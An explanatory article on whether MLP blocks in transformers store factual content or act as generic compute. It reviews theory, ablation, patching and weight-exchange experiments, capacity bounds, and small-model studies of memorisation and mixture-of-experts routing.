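# Do MLP blocks in transformers store content or act as generic compute? The evidence and the cross-task swap test

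## What attention heads and MLP blocks compute, and the two accounts of MLP blocks

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. It has a stack of layers, twelve in the smallest GPT-2 and many more in larger models. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, which many papers call a feed-forward network (FFN).

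Attention heads are easier to study than MLP blocks because one can plot which positions a head draws on. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) describes MLP blocks as arguably among the least understood parts of the architecture. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) estimates that they hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, with 8d² per layer against 4d² for attention, where d is the length of the model's internal vectors.

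On one account, MLP blocks store content in their weights, such as the association between France and Paris. On the other, they are generic compute, performing operations that serve many tasks, while the content of each answer comes from elsewhere. The difference matters in practice because people who edit a fact or disable a behaviour by changing a few components assume that those components are specific to it. Li and Subramani (2026) question that assumption in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*

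### One prompt through one layer

Take the prompt "The capital of France is", with one token per word. The model looks up a vector of d numbers for each token, and this vector starts the residual stream at that position, the running total to which every later component adds. Leaving out a normalisation step that mostly rescales the vectors, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a layer as two additions:

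`h' = h + Attn(h)`

`h_next = h' + MLP(h')`

An attention head working at position i first computes a weight for every position j up to and including i. It compares a "query" vector made from position i with a "key" vector made from position j, and a softmax (a function that turns scores into positive numbers with sum 1) converts the comparisons into weights a_ij. The head then adds this to the stream at i:

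`sum over j of a_ij · W_O W_V x_j`

If a head at the token "is" puts a weight of 0.8 on "France", its output there includes 0.8 times a linear transformation of the "France" vector. The transformation uses the matrices W_O and W_V, which are the same for every prompt, so only the weights a_ij and the vectors x_j change.

The MLP block comes next, and it has no access to other positions. At "is", it can use information about France only if a head in this layer or an earlier one has already copied it there. At "France", it has the country's name directly. The architecture therefore permits two routes to "Paris". MLP blocks at "France" could add facts about the country, which heads later copy to "is". Alternatively, heads could copy the country's name to "is", where MLP blocks convert it to the name of the capital.

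After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at "is" by an output matrix, which gives one score per token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum, the score of "Paris" is a sum too. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) splits it into one term per head, one per MLP block and one for the original embedding. This split is the basis for vocabulary readout, which applies the output matrix to a single block's output to see which words' scores it raises most. The terms cover only direct contributions, so a block whose term for "Paris" is near zero may still strongly affect the score by changing what later components receive.

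### Plain blocks, gated blocks and two kinds of gate

The original MLP block, without its constant terms, is

`MLP(x) = W_out f(W_in x)`

W_in maps the vector to a longer one, f acts on each entry separately (ReLU, the classic choice, sets negative entries to zero), and W_out maps the result back to length d. Each entry after f is the activation of one neuron. The model that Geva and colleagues studied had d = 1,024 and 4,096 neurons in each of 16 blocks. The output can also be written as a sum over neurons, each contributing its activation times a column of W_out. The input determines how much of each column the block adds but doesn't change the columns, and the storage account draws on this to describe the block as a memory with keys and values.

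Most recent models use a gated version, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, introduced in several forms:

`MLP(x) = W_down ( s(W_gate x) * W_up x )`

The asterisk means elementwise multiplication. In the most common form, SwiGLU, s(z) is z times the sigmoid of z. SwiGLU uses three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the size equal. SwiGLU still did better than ReLU on held-out text, with a log-perplexity of 1.636 against 1.677 (lower is better). He did not explain the improvement. PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen all adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026).

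The gate activation is s(W_gate x), which the model computes separately for every neuron at every position of every prompt. It can fall outside the range 0 to 1. In SwiGLU, s(z) is roughly z when z is large and positive, so the gate can amplify the value it multiplies as well as suppress it.

A mask gate is a number from 0 to 1 by which an experimenter multiplies a component's output. It is not part of the trained model. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) gives each attention head one such gate. The experimenter freezes the model's weights and adjusts the gates by gradient descent until the model predicts a task's answers as well as it can. Each head's gate then has the same value for every prompt in that task. Starting from these values, Nam and colleagues fit the gates twice more, once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0. Heads whose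 gates stay near 1 both times help the task, heads whose gates stay near 0 both times interfere with it, and heads whose gates follow the push are irrelevant. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) uses a variant in which every head ends up either on or off.

One can fit mask gates to MLP blocks or single neurons in the same way as to heads. A mask gate carries very little information, so it can scale down a block's output but cannot put "Paris" into a block that lacks it. A fitted mask is also just one workable selection of components among many. On a syntax task in the smallest Llama 3.2 model, only 1.2% of heads counted as helpful in all ten of Nam and colleagues' fitting runs, while 72.1% did in at least one.

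Gates in the same location can be of different kinds. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a language model with gates on its attention heads. Like Nam and colleagues' gates, these sit on heads, but they are built into the model and change from token to token depending on the input.

### Ablation, patching and circuits

Ablation means replacing a component's output with zero, or with its average over many prompts, and measuring what the model can no longer do. Ferrando and colleagues warn that replacing an output with zero can put the model in states it doesn't normally enter, so part of the damage may come from the intervention itself.

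Activation patching replaces a component's output in one run with its output from another run. In Ferrando and colleagues' illustration, replacing an MLP output in the run on "Rome is in" with the one from "Paris is in" changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France".

A circuit is the subset of components and connections that researchers have identified as causing a model's behaviour on a task. It may well be incomplete. Barez and colleagues note that an analysis can find one real causal path and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

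### Recall tasks and context tasks

Completing "The capital of France is" is a recall task because the prompt does not contain "Paris", so the answer has to come from the model's weights. If the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" comes first, it becomes a context task, which an attention head can solve by copying "Paris" from the prompt. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) call recall tasks "abstractive" and context tasks "extractive". They found that the middle and later MLP blocks were crucial for recall, while ablating a subset of these blocks reduced performance on context tasks comparatively little.

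An experiment that averages over both kinds of task would show moderate damage and miss the difference between them. Performance on a context task might also survive an exchange of MLP blocks because attention alone can solve the task, regardless of what the blocks held. Survival on such a task therefore doesn't show that MLP blocks act as generic compute.

The distinction is imperfect, though, because a task can require something from the weights without requiring a stored fact. One of Merullo and colleagues' tasks lists coloured objects, among them "a brown sheet of paper", and expects the answer "Brown" with a capital letter. The prompt contains the colour but not the exact token, so the task falls on the recall side, even though capitalising a word is a very generic operation.

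Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, draw another distinction, between predictions that depend only on the last token (after "in", "the" is likely) and predictions that combine several tokens. They put factual recall in the second group because the model must combine a subject and a relation from the prompt. For "Madrid is located in", Pythia-1B, a small open model, gives "the" a probability of 0.499 and "Spain" 0.079. Replacing MLP weights with a cruder, low-rank approximation makes the fact easier to recall, lowering "the" to 0.027 and raising "Spain" to 0.300. This is consistent with storage, since the truncation seems to have removed a stored habit of following "in" with "the". But a change in accuracy on a recall task is hard to interpret without knowing which words were competing with the answer.

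### The accounts and what they predict

The storage account holds that MLP weights contain particular associations, and that attention supplies the cue that retrieves them or carries the result to where the model uses it. Geva and colleagues argue for this account by linking each neuron to patterns in the training text and, in the upper layers, to the words likely to follow. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, derive a prediction from it. They train small transformers to memorise random strings of bits, then train them on new strings until the models forget the old ones. If the MLP stores the strings and attention only conveys which string is present, then putting the old MLP weights back while keeping the new attention weights should restore some recall of the old strings.

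On the generic account, MLP blocks apply operations to whatever is in the stream, and attention either delivers the content or selects the task. Merullo and colleagues report an example of the version in which attention delivers the content. They took an MLP output from GPT-2 Medium that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" and inserted it into runs on meaningless text where the model was about to output "China". It pushed the model towards "Beijing". The vector therefore acts more like a step from country to capital than an encoding of "Warsaw", and the pairing of countries with capitals lies in how the model arranges its vectors for countries and cities. Merullo and colleagues still present their work as support for MLP blocks specialising in factual recall, so the same results can be cited for either account. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) supports the version in which attention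 selects the task. It reports that vectors drawn from attention heads, added to a run whose prompt contains no worked examples, improve performance on tasks such as naming a country's capital. A later part of the model must still supply the capital, and the result doesn't identify which part.

On mixed accounts, the role of MLP blocks varies. It may vary with the layer. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) crudely rounds the weights of one component of GPT-2 at a time and finds that attention matters most in the first and last layers, MLP blocks matter most in layers 2 to 4, and neither matters very much in layers 5 to 9. The role may also vary with the task, as the gap between recall and context suggests. MLP blocks may also share the work with attention. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) concludes that MLP blocks do most of the memorising but that learned attention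 contributes too much to ignore. The answer may also depend on the size of the unit studied. Li and Subramani found that circuits for different tasks contain largely the same whole MLP blocks, while circuits made of single neurons are much more specific to their task.

| Account | Remove an MLP block | Read its output as words | Exchange it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored content | Particular answers fail, such as Paris for France, while capitals held in other blocks survive; context tasks suffer little | The output favours the answer itself and differs from country to country | The answers follow the MLP block |
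| Generic compute | Every task that needs the operation suffers, and all capitals suffer about equally | The output favours no particular answer, or strengthens one already present in the stream | The answers follow attention, and the replacement works about as well |
| Mixed | The damage depends on the layer and the kind of task | Some layers give readable answers and others do not | Whole blocks exchange well and selected neurons badly, or early layers well and late ones badly |

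Nearly any result fits the mixed row, so it is worth testing only if someone predicts beforehand which layers, tasks or units will behave in which way.

The other two rows overlap more than they appear to in the table. Li and Subramani's shared blocks are what we would expect if MLP blocks act as generic compute. But a block with thousands of neurons could also store facts about geography, arithmetic and grammar. It too would appear in every task's circuit, and removing it would hurt performance on every task. Ablating whole blocks therefore distinguishes the two accounts poorly, unless one also checks whether the damage affects particular answers or a whole relation at once.

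What an exchange experiment shows depends largely on what it exchanges. Moving weights between checkpoints, as Nguyen and colleagues do, moves whatever the block stores. Patching an output moves only what the block computed for one prompt. The patch can carry over its original answer, as in Ferrando and colleagues' illustration ("France"), or produce the answer that fits the new context, as in Merullo and colleagues' work ("Beijing"). The swap test runs a task with its own attention components and another task's MLP gates. When those are mask gates, the test moves no weights and changes only which MLP components stay on. If two tasks' masks leave the same blocks on, the swap will preserve performance whichever account is true.

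## What theory shows an MLP block can store or compute

The storage account starts from a piece of algebra. Geva and colleagues write the plain MLP block, without its constant terms, as

`FF(x) = f(x K^T) V`

This is the earlier formula with vectors laid out as rows, so that K is W_in and V is W_out transposed. Each neuron i has one row in each matrix, k_i in K and v_i in V. Multiplying x by K^T gives one number per neuron, the dot product x · k_i, which is large when x points in the direction of k_i. The function f turns this number into the neuron's activation m_i, which scales v_i in the output:

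`m_i = f(x · k_i)`

`FF(x) = sum over i of m_i v_i`

Geva and colleagues call k_i a key and v_i a value because the formula nearly matches that of a neural memory, an older network component that computes softmax(x K^T) V. The softmax forces a neural memory's coefficients to sum to 1, but an MLP block's coefficients have no such limit, so the block can output several values at full strength, or none.

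Any network with one hidden layer fits this formula, even one with random weights, so the algebra can't show that a block stores anything. Geva and colleagues conjecture that neurons are linked to text patterns and likely next words, and then test this on a trained model.

### Tiny blocks with the same form

Suppose the vector x has a coordinate x_France, which is 1 if France is the subject and 0 otherwise, and a coordinate x_capital, which is 1 if the prompt asks for a capital. Take a single neuron with the activation

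`ReLU(x_France + x_capital - 1)`

and let its value be the vector for "Paris". If both coordinates are 1, the activation is 1 and the block writes "Paris". If only one of them is 1, the activation is 0 and the block writes nothing. Poland needs a second neuron with "Warsaw" as its value. This block stores content, since the answer is in its weights and each new country takes up another neuron.

Now take two neurons that read a single number x, with keys 1 and -1 and values 1 and -1:

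`ReLU(x) - ReLU(-x)`

For x = 3 this gives 3 - 0 = 3, and for x = -2 it gives 0 - 2 = -2, so the block returns its input. With 2d neurons it does the same for a vector of length d, and with different values it can apply any fixed linear transformation. This is generic compute done with keys and values, and the block's size doesn't depend on how many different inputs it processes.

A recall task may need only a generic block. Suppose the model arranges its vectors so that adding one fixed vector o to any country's vector gives the vector for its capital. Then one neuron with activation ReLU(x_capital) and value o can produce the capital of every country, because the residual stream adds o to the country vector already there. The block's weights don't store any country-capital pairs. The push from China towards Beijing that Merullo and colleagues observed looks like a rough version of this.

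Depending on how a model arranges its vectors, an MLP block may also have to store a simple rule case by case. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) trained MLP blocks to map every token to itself. Each token's input and output vectors were random and independent of each other, so the block had to learn each pair separately. The number of tokens it could handle grew roughly in proportion to its number of weights, as it would for a list of facts.

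Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *MLPs are Hebbians* that an MLP block is exactly a memory of examples. If the block's outputs are recorded on a varied enough set of inputs (a certain covariance matrix must be invertible), its output on any new input equals a weighted sum of the recorded outputs, with weights that depend on how similar the new input is to each recorded one. The theorem also applies to the block that returns its input. Recording that block at 3 and -2 is enough to describe it as a memory of the pairs 3→3 and -2→-2, so the theorem doesn't separate the two accounts either. It is useful for working out how much a block could store.

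### How many facts fit into a block

The simplest way to store facts is to set aside neurons for each one, as in the France example. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) uses three neurons for every possible subject-answer pair, so that any two of subject, relation and answer retrieve the third. With 100 subjects and 50 answers, this takes 15,000 neurons. The construction assumes that all token vectors are at right angles to one another, which keeps facts from interfering but requires at least as many dimensions as there are tokens.

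Weights can store many more associations if the vectors are allowed to overlap. Nichani and colleagues show this for a single d × d matrix, built by adding up one matrix per fact. It can hold only d associations if the vectors are at right angles, but close to d², up to logarithmic factors, if they are random. They prove a similar result for MLP blocks, whose capacity is nearly proportional to the number of weights.

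Garcia and colleagues give a closed-form recipe for a gated block that reaches the best possible scaling:

`MLP(x) = B (A x * G x)`

A and G are random matrices, and B is a sum with one term per fact. Each term links a fact's answer to the pattern its key produces in the neurons. None of the three matrices is trained. When the block receives the key of one fact, it outputs a mixture of all the stored answers, each weighted by approximately the squared dot product of its key with the key received. For keys of length 1, the correct answer gets a weight of about 1, and an answer whose key has a dot product of 0.1 with the key received gets about 0.01.

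Each wrong answer adds little, but the interference builds up as facts accumulate. The margin is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the closest competitor. For keys and values spread evenly over all directions, Garcia and colleagues prove that the smallest margin satisfies

`margin ≥ 1 - C sqrt(F log F / (m d))`

where F is the number of facts, m the number of neurons and C a constant. The block retrieves every fact if this is positive, so m times d has to grow as F log F. Doubling the facts takes slightly more than double the weights. No design can improve on this rate if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, because picking one of F answers takes about log F bits and there are F facts. (The recipe itself uses real-valued weights, and with limited precision its total cost in bits rises by another logarithmic factor.) If the keys or values crowd together, as they do in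 real language models, the block needs more weights for the same facts.

This block stores all its facts in B, spread over every neuron, and none in A or the gate matrix G. Removing one neuron would weaken all the facts slightly. An experimenter who saw such even damage might conclude that the neuron performed a generic operation, even though the block only stores facts. Selective damage from removing single neurons is therefore evidence for storage, but a lack of selective damage is only weak evidence against it.

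### What attention has to deliver

Inside a transformer, the block receives whatever the attention heads have assembled, which is only approximately the key of a fact. Garcia and colleagues define the attention noise as the largest distance between a fact's key and any vector that attention might deliver in its place. Their guarantee for a one-layer transformer requires, up to a constant,

`noise ≤ c / (L · sqrt(F log F / d))`

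Here c is a positive number that the margin must exceed, and L is the block's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. Attention must be more precise when the block holds more facts or has a larger L. The noise also grew with the number of irrelevant tokens in the prompt. In one experiment, a block held every fact, but the transformer around it failed to retrieve many of them until the margin was well above zero. Similarly, a swap test could fail because the other task's components deliver a slightly wrong vector, even if the MLP block holds what is needed.

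An MLP block with more capacity can be harder for a transformer to use. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) found that rescaling the vectors let a block store more facts but also raised its Lipschitz constant, and the transformer then retrieved a smaller share of those facts.

Dugan and colleagues also tested where the facts were stored. They trained a one-layer transformer around a frozen fact-storing block, replaced the block with one that held different facts, and scored the model on the new facts without further training. Accuracy was above 99%, so the answers changed with the block. But to get this result, they had removed the residual connections and fixed attention's value and output matrices to the identity. Attention could otherwise have stored facts in those matrices, so the experiment shows that a transformer can work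 with a replaceable store but gives little evidence about where an unrestricted model would put its facts.

Nichani and colleagues prove that attention can store facts. In their task, the input contains a subject and a relation among noise tokens, and the model must produce the answer. No two relations share an answer. One attention layer with no MLP block can reach 100% accuracy if the number of attention weights grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. With an MLP block, the number of MLP weights can grow instead, although attention must still be large enough to pick out the subject and the relation.

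### Dictionaries behind a router

In a mixture-of-experts transformer, several smaller MLP blocks (experts) replace each large one, and a router chooses which to use at each position. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a transformer of this kind in which attention identifies the task and the experts hold the content. Each task has a dictionary of pairs, such as Paris and France, which fill the two blanks in templates such as "_ is in _."

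The construction has one layer and two attention heads. The first head outputs a vector that depends only on the template and the position reached in it, and the second outputs a vector that depends only on the subject. The router reads only the first vector and sends the input to the expert for that task. Some of the expert's neurons map the first vector to the next word of the template, and the rest map the subject to its partner in the dictionary.

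An expert needs at most LT + N neurons, where T is its number of templates, L is the maximum number of words in a template, and N is the maximum number of pairs in a dictionary. With five templates of up to ten words and a limit of 200 pairs, it needs at most 250 neurons, however many other tasks the model handles. If the router sent "Paris is in" to the expert for languages and countries, that expert's dictionary would have no entry for Paris.

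Nandakumar and colleagues prove the same for an ordinary transformer, whose single MLP block holds all the dictionaries side by side. During any one task, large negative constants keep the other tasks' neurons at zero, so deleting those neurons doesn't affect that task. The tasks would then share the block but no neurons, an extreme version of the pattern that Li and Subramani found.

### Attention heads that do the work of neurons

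The constructions so far show what an MLP block can do, but attention can do the same jobs. Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, prove that one attention head can reproduce one neuron exactly. The proof works for SiLU, the function z times the sigmoid of z, which the first section called s.

Add a constant token to the text, and let the head at each position attend only to that position and to the constant token. Let z be the neuron's input, x · k. Set the head's score to 0 for its own position and to -z for the constant token. The softmax then gives its own position a weight of sigmoid(z). Choose the head's other matrices so that its own position contributes z times the neuron's value vector v, and the constant token contributes nothing. The head outputs

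`sigmoid(z) · z · v = SiLU(z) · v`

which is what the neuron would have written. One such head per neuron replaces the whole block. Rescaled versions of SiLU come close to ReLU and GeLU, another common activation function, so the method covers blocks that use those approximately. As stated, the theorem is about plain blocks and doesn't extend to the gated ones in most recent models. It also relies on residual connections, without which the constant token would vanish after one layer.

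Huben and Morris calculate that converting GPT-3's neurons this way would add 49,152 attention heads to each layer, which normally has 96. Dropping the unusual restriction on where heads may attend would require putting enormous values in the weights (around 1.6 billion in their GPT-2 example), which would interfere with training. The new heads never read any other word of the text. Each is a neuron written as an attention head, with the same key and value, and would store "Paris" just as the neuron did.

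*Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that two attention layers with added linear maps can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences, as long as the inputs stay within a bounded region. In the basic step, a head approximates a ReLU-like function by choosing from a list of p evenly spaced output values. If the outputs range from 0 to 1 and p is 100, the spacing adds an error of at most 0.01. The softmax adds a smaller error if its choice is sharp enough. The head thus carries out a generic operation by looking up stored values. *Attention Mechanism, Max-Affine Partition, and Universal Approximation* (2025) shows that one layer with one head is enough for universal approximation, again with added linear maps.

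### What training finds

These results are mostly proofs that suitable weights exist. They show that an MLP block can do things other than store content and that attention can hold facts, but they don't show which of the possible solutions a trained model contains.

There is some evidence that training can reach such solutions. A single step of gradient descent on a simple loss produces Nichani and colleagues' matrix of associations. Garcia and colleagues found that trained blocks needed only a sixth to a tenth as many weights as their best closed-form block to store the same number of facts. The trained blocks may, however, organise those facts differently from the closed-form construction.

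Nandakumar and colleagues' own experiments suggest that models don't assign each task to a single expert by default. They trained one-layer mixture-of-experts models on relations from WikiData5M, a public collection of facts, with 200 pairs of names and five templates per relation. With 20 tasks and 7 experts, training spread each task over several experts, with or without the usual penalty for uneven use of the experts. Tasks were assigned to particular experts only when an additional loss trained the model to use a specified expert for each token. Accuracy was similar in all three cases, so a model can do well on these tasks without keeping its knowledge of each task in one expert.

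## Small transformers trained on known data

Researchers who train a small transformer on data they made up know exactly what there was to memorise, which helps them study what training puts into the weights. Nguyen and colleagues used sequences of 100 bits, each set by a fair coin flip. The earlier bits give no clue to the later ones, so no general-purpose operation can continue the sequence, and a model that continues it correctly must have that sequence in its weights.

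### Old MLP weights with new attention weights

Nguyen and colleagues generated 100,000 bit sequences and showed the model some far more often than others, with the first appearing 100 times as often as the hundredth. The model had to predict each bit from the bits before it. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and they counted a sequence as memorised once the model reached 90%, averaged over all positions. Even a model that had memorised every sequence perfectly would score below 100%, because it would need the first bits to identify the sequence, and telling 100,000 sequences apart takes about 17 bits.

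The experiments used 12-layer models similar to GPT-2 and one-layer models, in which a single attention layer feeds a three-layer MLP block. The largest one-layer model had about 57 million parameters. The one-layer models memorised about 0.5 bits per parameter, and the 12-layer models memorised about 1.

The exchange experiment used the one-layer models. After 40,000 training steps, Nguyen and colleagues saved the weights and replaced every sequence with a new random one. After another 40,000 steps, the model was accurate on the new sequences and had forgotten the old ones. They then built a hybrid from the final attention weights and the saved MLP weights. Without further training, its accuracy on the old sequences was above chance.

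This tests storage directly because the final model and the hybrid have the same attention weights, but only the hybrid can recall any part of the old sequences. The old MLP weights must therefore supply something that recall needs, and exchanging gates could not show this.

The result is weaker than it may sound, though. Nguyen and colleagues plot the hybrid's accuracy but describe it only as above chance. An accuracy of 60%, for example, could mean that the hybrid recalled a fifth of the sequences perfectly and guessed the rest, or that it predicted every bit slightly better than chance.

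Incomplete recovery has at least two possible explanations. Some of the old content may have been in the old attention weights, which the hybrid lacks. Or the old MLP weights may contain all of it but respond incorrectly to the output of attention weights that had changed over 40,000 steps. Dugan and colleagues, whose replacement blocks worked almost perfectly, prevented this kind of mismatch by making the transformer and the block use the same token vectors and stopping attention from transforming them. Nguyen and colleagues' models had no such constraints.

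The reverse hybrid, with old attention weights and new MLP weights, would help separate these explanations, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report one, so we can't tell how much of the old content was in the MLP weights. If it scored above chance on the old sequences, the old attention weights would hold some of the content too. A score at chance would strengthen the case for the MLP block as the main store, although a mismatch between the old and new weights could also produce that result.

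The final attention weights developed from weights trained on the old sequences, so they may also contain traces of those sequences that only the old MLP weights can use. Attention weights from a model never trained on the old sequences would contain no such traces, but that model would probably arrange its internal vectors so differently that the old MLP weights couldn't use them.

### What attention passes to the MLP block

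If the MLP block stores the sequences, attention has to convey which one is in progress. To check this, Nguyen and colleagues showed the models 1,000 sequences outside the training data and trained a linear classifier to identify each sequence from the attention output. Its accuracy was above 80% from early in training and kept improving, compared with 0.1% for guessing. A classifier reading the MLP output improved at first, levelled off well below 50%, and then got worse. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this is because the MLP block has to predict the next bit and doesn't need to preserve the identity of the sequence.

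The model had never trained on these sequences, so its attention weights could not have stored them. The heads must have learned a way of encoding any sequence. The attention patterns are consistent with this, because each head attends to the same few positions regardless of how much of the sequence has appeared. In these models, then, attention seems to be general-purpose and the MLP block seems to store the content, which is roughly the reverse of the generic account. The decline in the MLP classifier is weaker evidence, because a block that computed the next bit by a rule would not need to preserve the sequence's identity either.

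Nguyen and colleagues also copied each model every 50 steps, froze the copy's attention weights, and trained only its MLP weights on new sequences. Copies learned the new sequences better when the classifier could identify sequences more accurately from the copies' attention output. This shows that a model can memorise new sequences by changing only its MLP weights. The result also helps explain why models memorised the second set of sequences faster than the first. The largest one-layer model learned some sequences in the second set after seeing them once.

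With the attention weights kept at zero throughout training, the models failed to learn the sequences. Either account would predict this, because without attention the MLP block receives only the current bit and its position, which aren't enough to identify a sequence.

The effect of MLP width is harder to reconcile with this account. Making the MLP block narrower than the model's internal vectors hurt performance substantially, but making it wider than them barely helped. If the block's size were the only limit on storage, extra width should have kept helping. The limit may instead be how much information the attention heads can pass on, which is also the bottleneck in Nguyen and colleagues' theory. Or 50,000 training steps may have been too few for the model to learn to use the extra width.

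### Freezing one part at random values

Another approach is to stop one part of the model from learning. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong and colleagues compared ordinary transformers with three restricted versions. One had MLP weights frozen at their random starting values. Another had frozen query and key weights, so the heads could not learn which positions to draw on but could still learn what to copy from them. The third, MixiT, mixed positions in a fixed random pattern that was the same for every input.

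In the memorisation test, two-layer models had to learn 262,144 random key-value pairs. Each value was one of 512 numbers, so it carried 9 bits of information. In the retrieval test, the prompt contained up to 30 pairs followed by one of the keys, and separately tuned models had to output that key's value.

| Model | Trained parameters (memorisation) | Random pairs memorised | Bits per trained parameter | Retrieval from the prompt |
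|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything trained | 790,400 | 100% | 2.98 | 100% |
| Frozen MLP weights | 394,880 | 19% | 1.13 | 100% |
| Frozen query and key weights | 724,352 | 69% | 2.25 | 97.01% |
| MixiT | 724,736 | 67% | 2.18 | 11.24% |

One sentence in the paper gives 1.13 as the figure for frozen query and key weights, but the accuracies and parameter counts show that it is the figure for frozen MLP weights.

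Freezing the MLP weights reduced memorisation the most. It also removed half of the trainable parameters, but this doesn't explain the whole loss, because the bits stored per remaining trainable parameter fell by more than half. The rest of the model still memorised 19% of the pairs, nearly 100 times what guessing would achieve, so the model could also store pairs outside the MLP weights.

Freezing the query and key weights reduced memorisation less in total than freezing the MLP weights did, but more per frozen parameter. It removed about 66,000 trainable parameters and 730,000 bits of memorised content, or 11 bits per frozen parameter, compared with about 5 for the MLP weights. Since the full model stored only 2.98 bits per parameter, the query and key weights are unlikely to have held all of the lost content themselves. More likely, learned attention helps the MLP blocks use their own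 capacity, which is close to Dong and colleagues' conclusion that the two collaborate.

On retrieval, which is a context task, models with random MLP weights did as well as fully trained ones. However, the models with random weights learned the task with those weights in place. A model trained normally may come to rely on its MLP blocks even for retrieval, and swapping them could then hurt its performance.

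Dong and colleagues' arithmetic test is evidence for generic compute. They trained MixiT on 50,000 sums of two ten-digit numbers, and it got 100% on 4,000 new sums, while the ordinary transformer got 98.58%. There are nearly 10²⁰ possible pairs of such numbers, so the model can't have stored a list of answers. MixiT's attention layers mix positions in a fixed way, so they perform only linear operations, and nearly all of the nonlinear work, such as carrying digits, has to happen in the MLP blocks. MLP blocks of the same design can therefore store arbitrary pairs or learn a procedure, depending on the training data.

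*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) found that less diverse training data weakened symbolic mechanisms, which apply a rule to whatever tokens appear, in both a transformer and a plain MLP with no attention. The MLP, which received the whole sequence at once, learned such a mechanism in all five runs, so rule-following doesn't require attention. An MLP block inside a transformer never receives the whole sequence directly, so the result doesn't show what the block would learn with attention beside it.

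### A stored habit and a lookup in the same model

The tasks so far mainly require memorising, looking something up in the prompt, or following a rule. Chen and colleagues designed one in which memorising and looking up compete. Each text is a string of 256 characters in which a trigger character, say q, keeps reappearing. Half the time q is followed by a character chosen for that text, and half the time by a noise character, say #, which is the same in every text. So q leads to m or # in one text, and to t or # in another. Each text ends with q, and the model has to predict the next character. It can find m or t in the prompt, while its weights can store the link from q to # because that link is the same in every text.

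The two-layer model predicted # about half the time, matching its training data. When Chen and colleagues removed the second MLP block, the model gave the text's own character a probability of about 0.98. The second attention layer was already attending to places where that character followed q and ignoring places where # followed it. The MLP block therefore stored the link from q to #, while attention looked up the text's own character, so removing the block made the model better at this context task.

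Chen and colleagues' theory suggests why the link ended up in the MLP block. They analyse a simplified one-layer model at the start of training, when every head spreads its attention evenly. The attention output is then an average over the whole text, which weakens the signal linking q to # by a factor of N, the number of ordinary characters. The MLP block reads q directly at the last position. The number of examples it needs to learn the link hardly grows with N, whereas the number attention needs is roughly proportional to N. Once the MLP block has learned the link, the next training step pushes attention towards the text's own character. The proof covers only these first steps and assumes a linear MLP block and token vectors at right angles to one another.

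When Chen and colleagues trained a model without MLP blocks on the same data, attention stored the link instead. Its value matrix (W_V in the first section) held both the link and the information needed for the lookup. Replacing that matrix with a low-rank approximation could remove the link and leave the lookup intact, at least when the noise was not too frequent.

They found a similar order of learning in Pythia-1B, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. For prompts such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", the model assigned a high probability to "the" from about step 10. It began to prefer the correct name only after about 2,000 steps. At step 14,000, replacing some MLP weights with a low-rank approximation raised the ratio of the name's probability to that of "the" from 2.3 to 12.3.

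The removed parts of MLP weights may sometimes help the model. Chen and colleagues applied the same technique to models solving GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With one worked example in the prompt, it raised the accuracy of Phi-3, a small language model, from 56.0% to 66.1%. With eight examples, Phi-3's accuracy fell slightly, from 82.7% to 82.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 56.0% to 53.8%.

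### Smaller MLP blocks and busier attention

In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) made a less extreme change than removing MLP blocks altogether. They kept the total number of MLP parameters almost constant and changed how many each token could use. Their main task was to add 7 to a three-digit number. The one-layer models wrote the digits in reverse order, so that carries moved from left to right.

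The ordinary MLP block had 256 neurons, all available to every token. The mixture-of-experts version had four experts with 64 neurons each, and a router chose one expert per token. Both designs solved the task. Smithline and Mascioli set the MLP output to zero after training and measured how many digits were still correct. The ordinary model got 11.9%, close to guessing. The mixture-of-experts model got 44.3%, though this varied considerably between runs. Its attention layer had learned to do much more of the task than the ordinary model's attention layer had.

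They trained several other models to find the cause:

| MLP design | Digits correct with the MLP output removed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, 256 neurons | 11.9% |
| Gated, no experts | 9.7% |
| Ordinary, 64 neurons | 23.7% |
| Four experts, two per token | 18.7% |
| Four experts, one per token, learned router | 44.3% |
| Four experts, one per token, random router | 49.1% |

Replacing the 256-neuron block with a smaller ordinary block closes about 12 of the 32 percentage points separating it from the mixture of experts. Smithline and Mascioli attribute the rest to dividing the inputs among experts. A frozen random router had about the same effect, so the router doesn't have to learn a sensible division. Giving each token two experts removed most of the effect.

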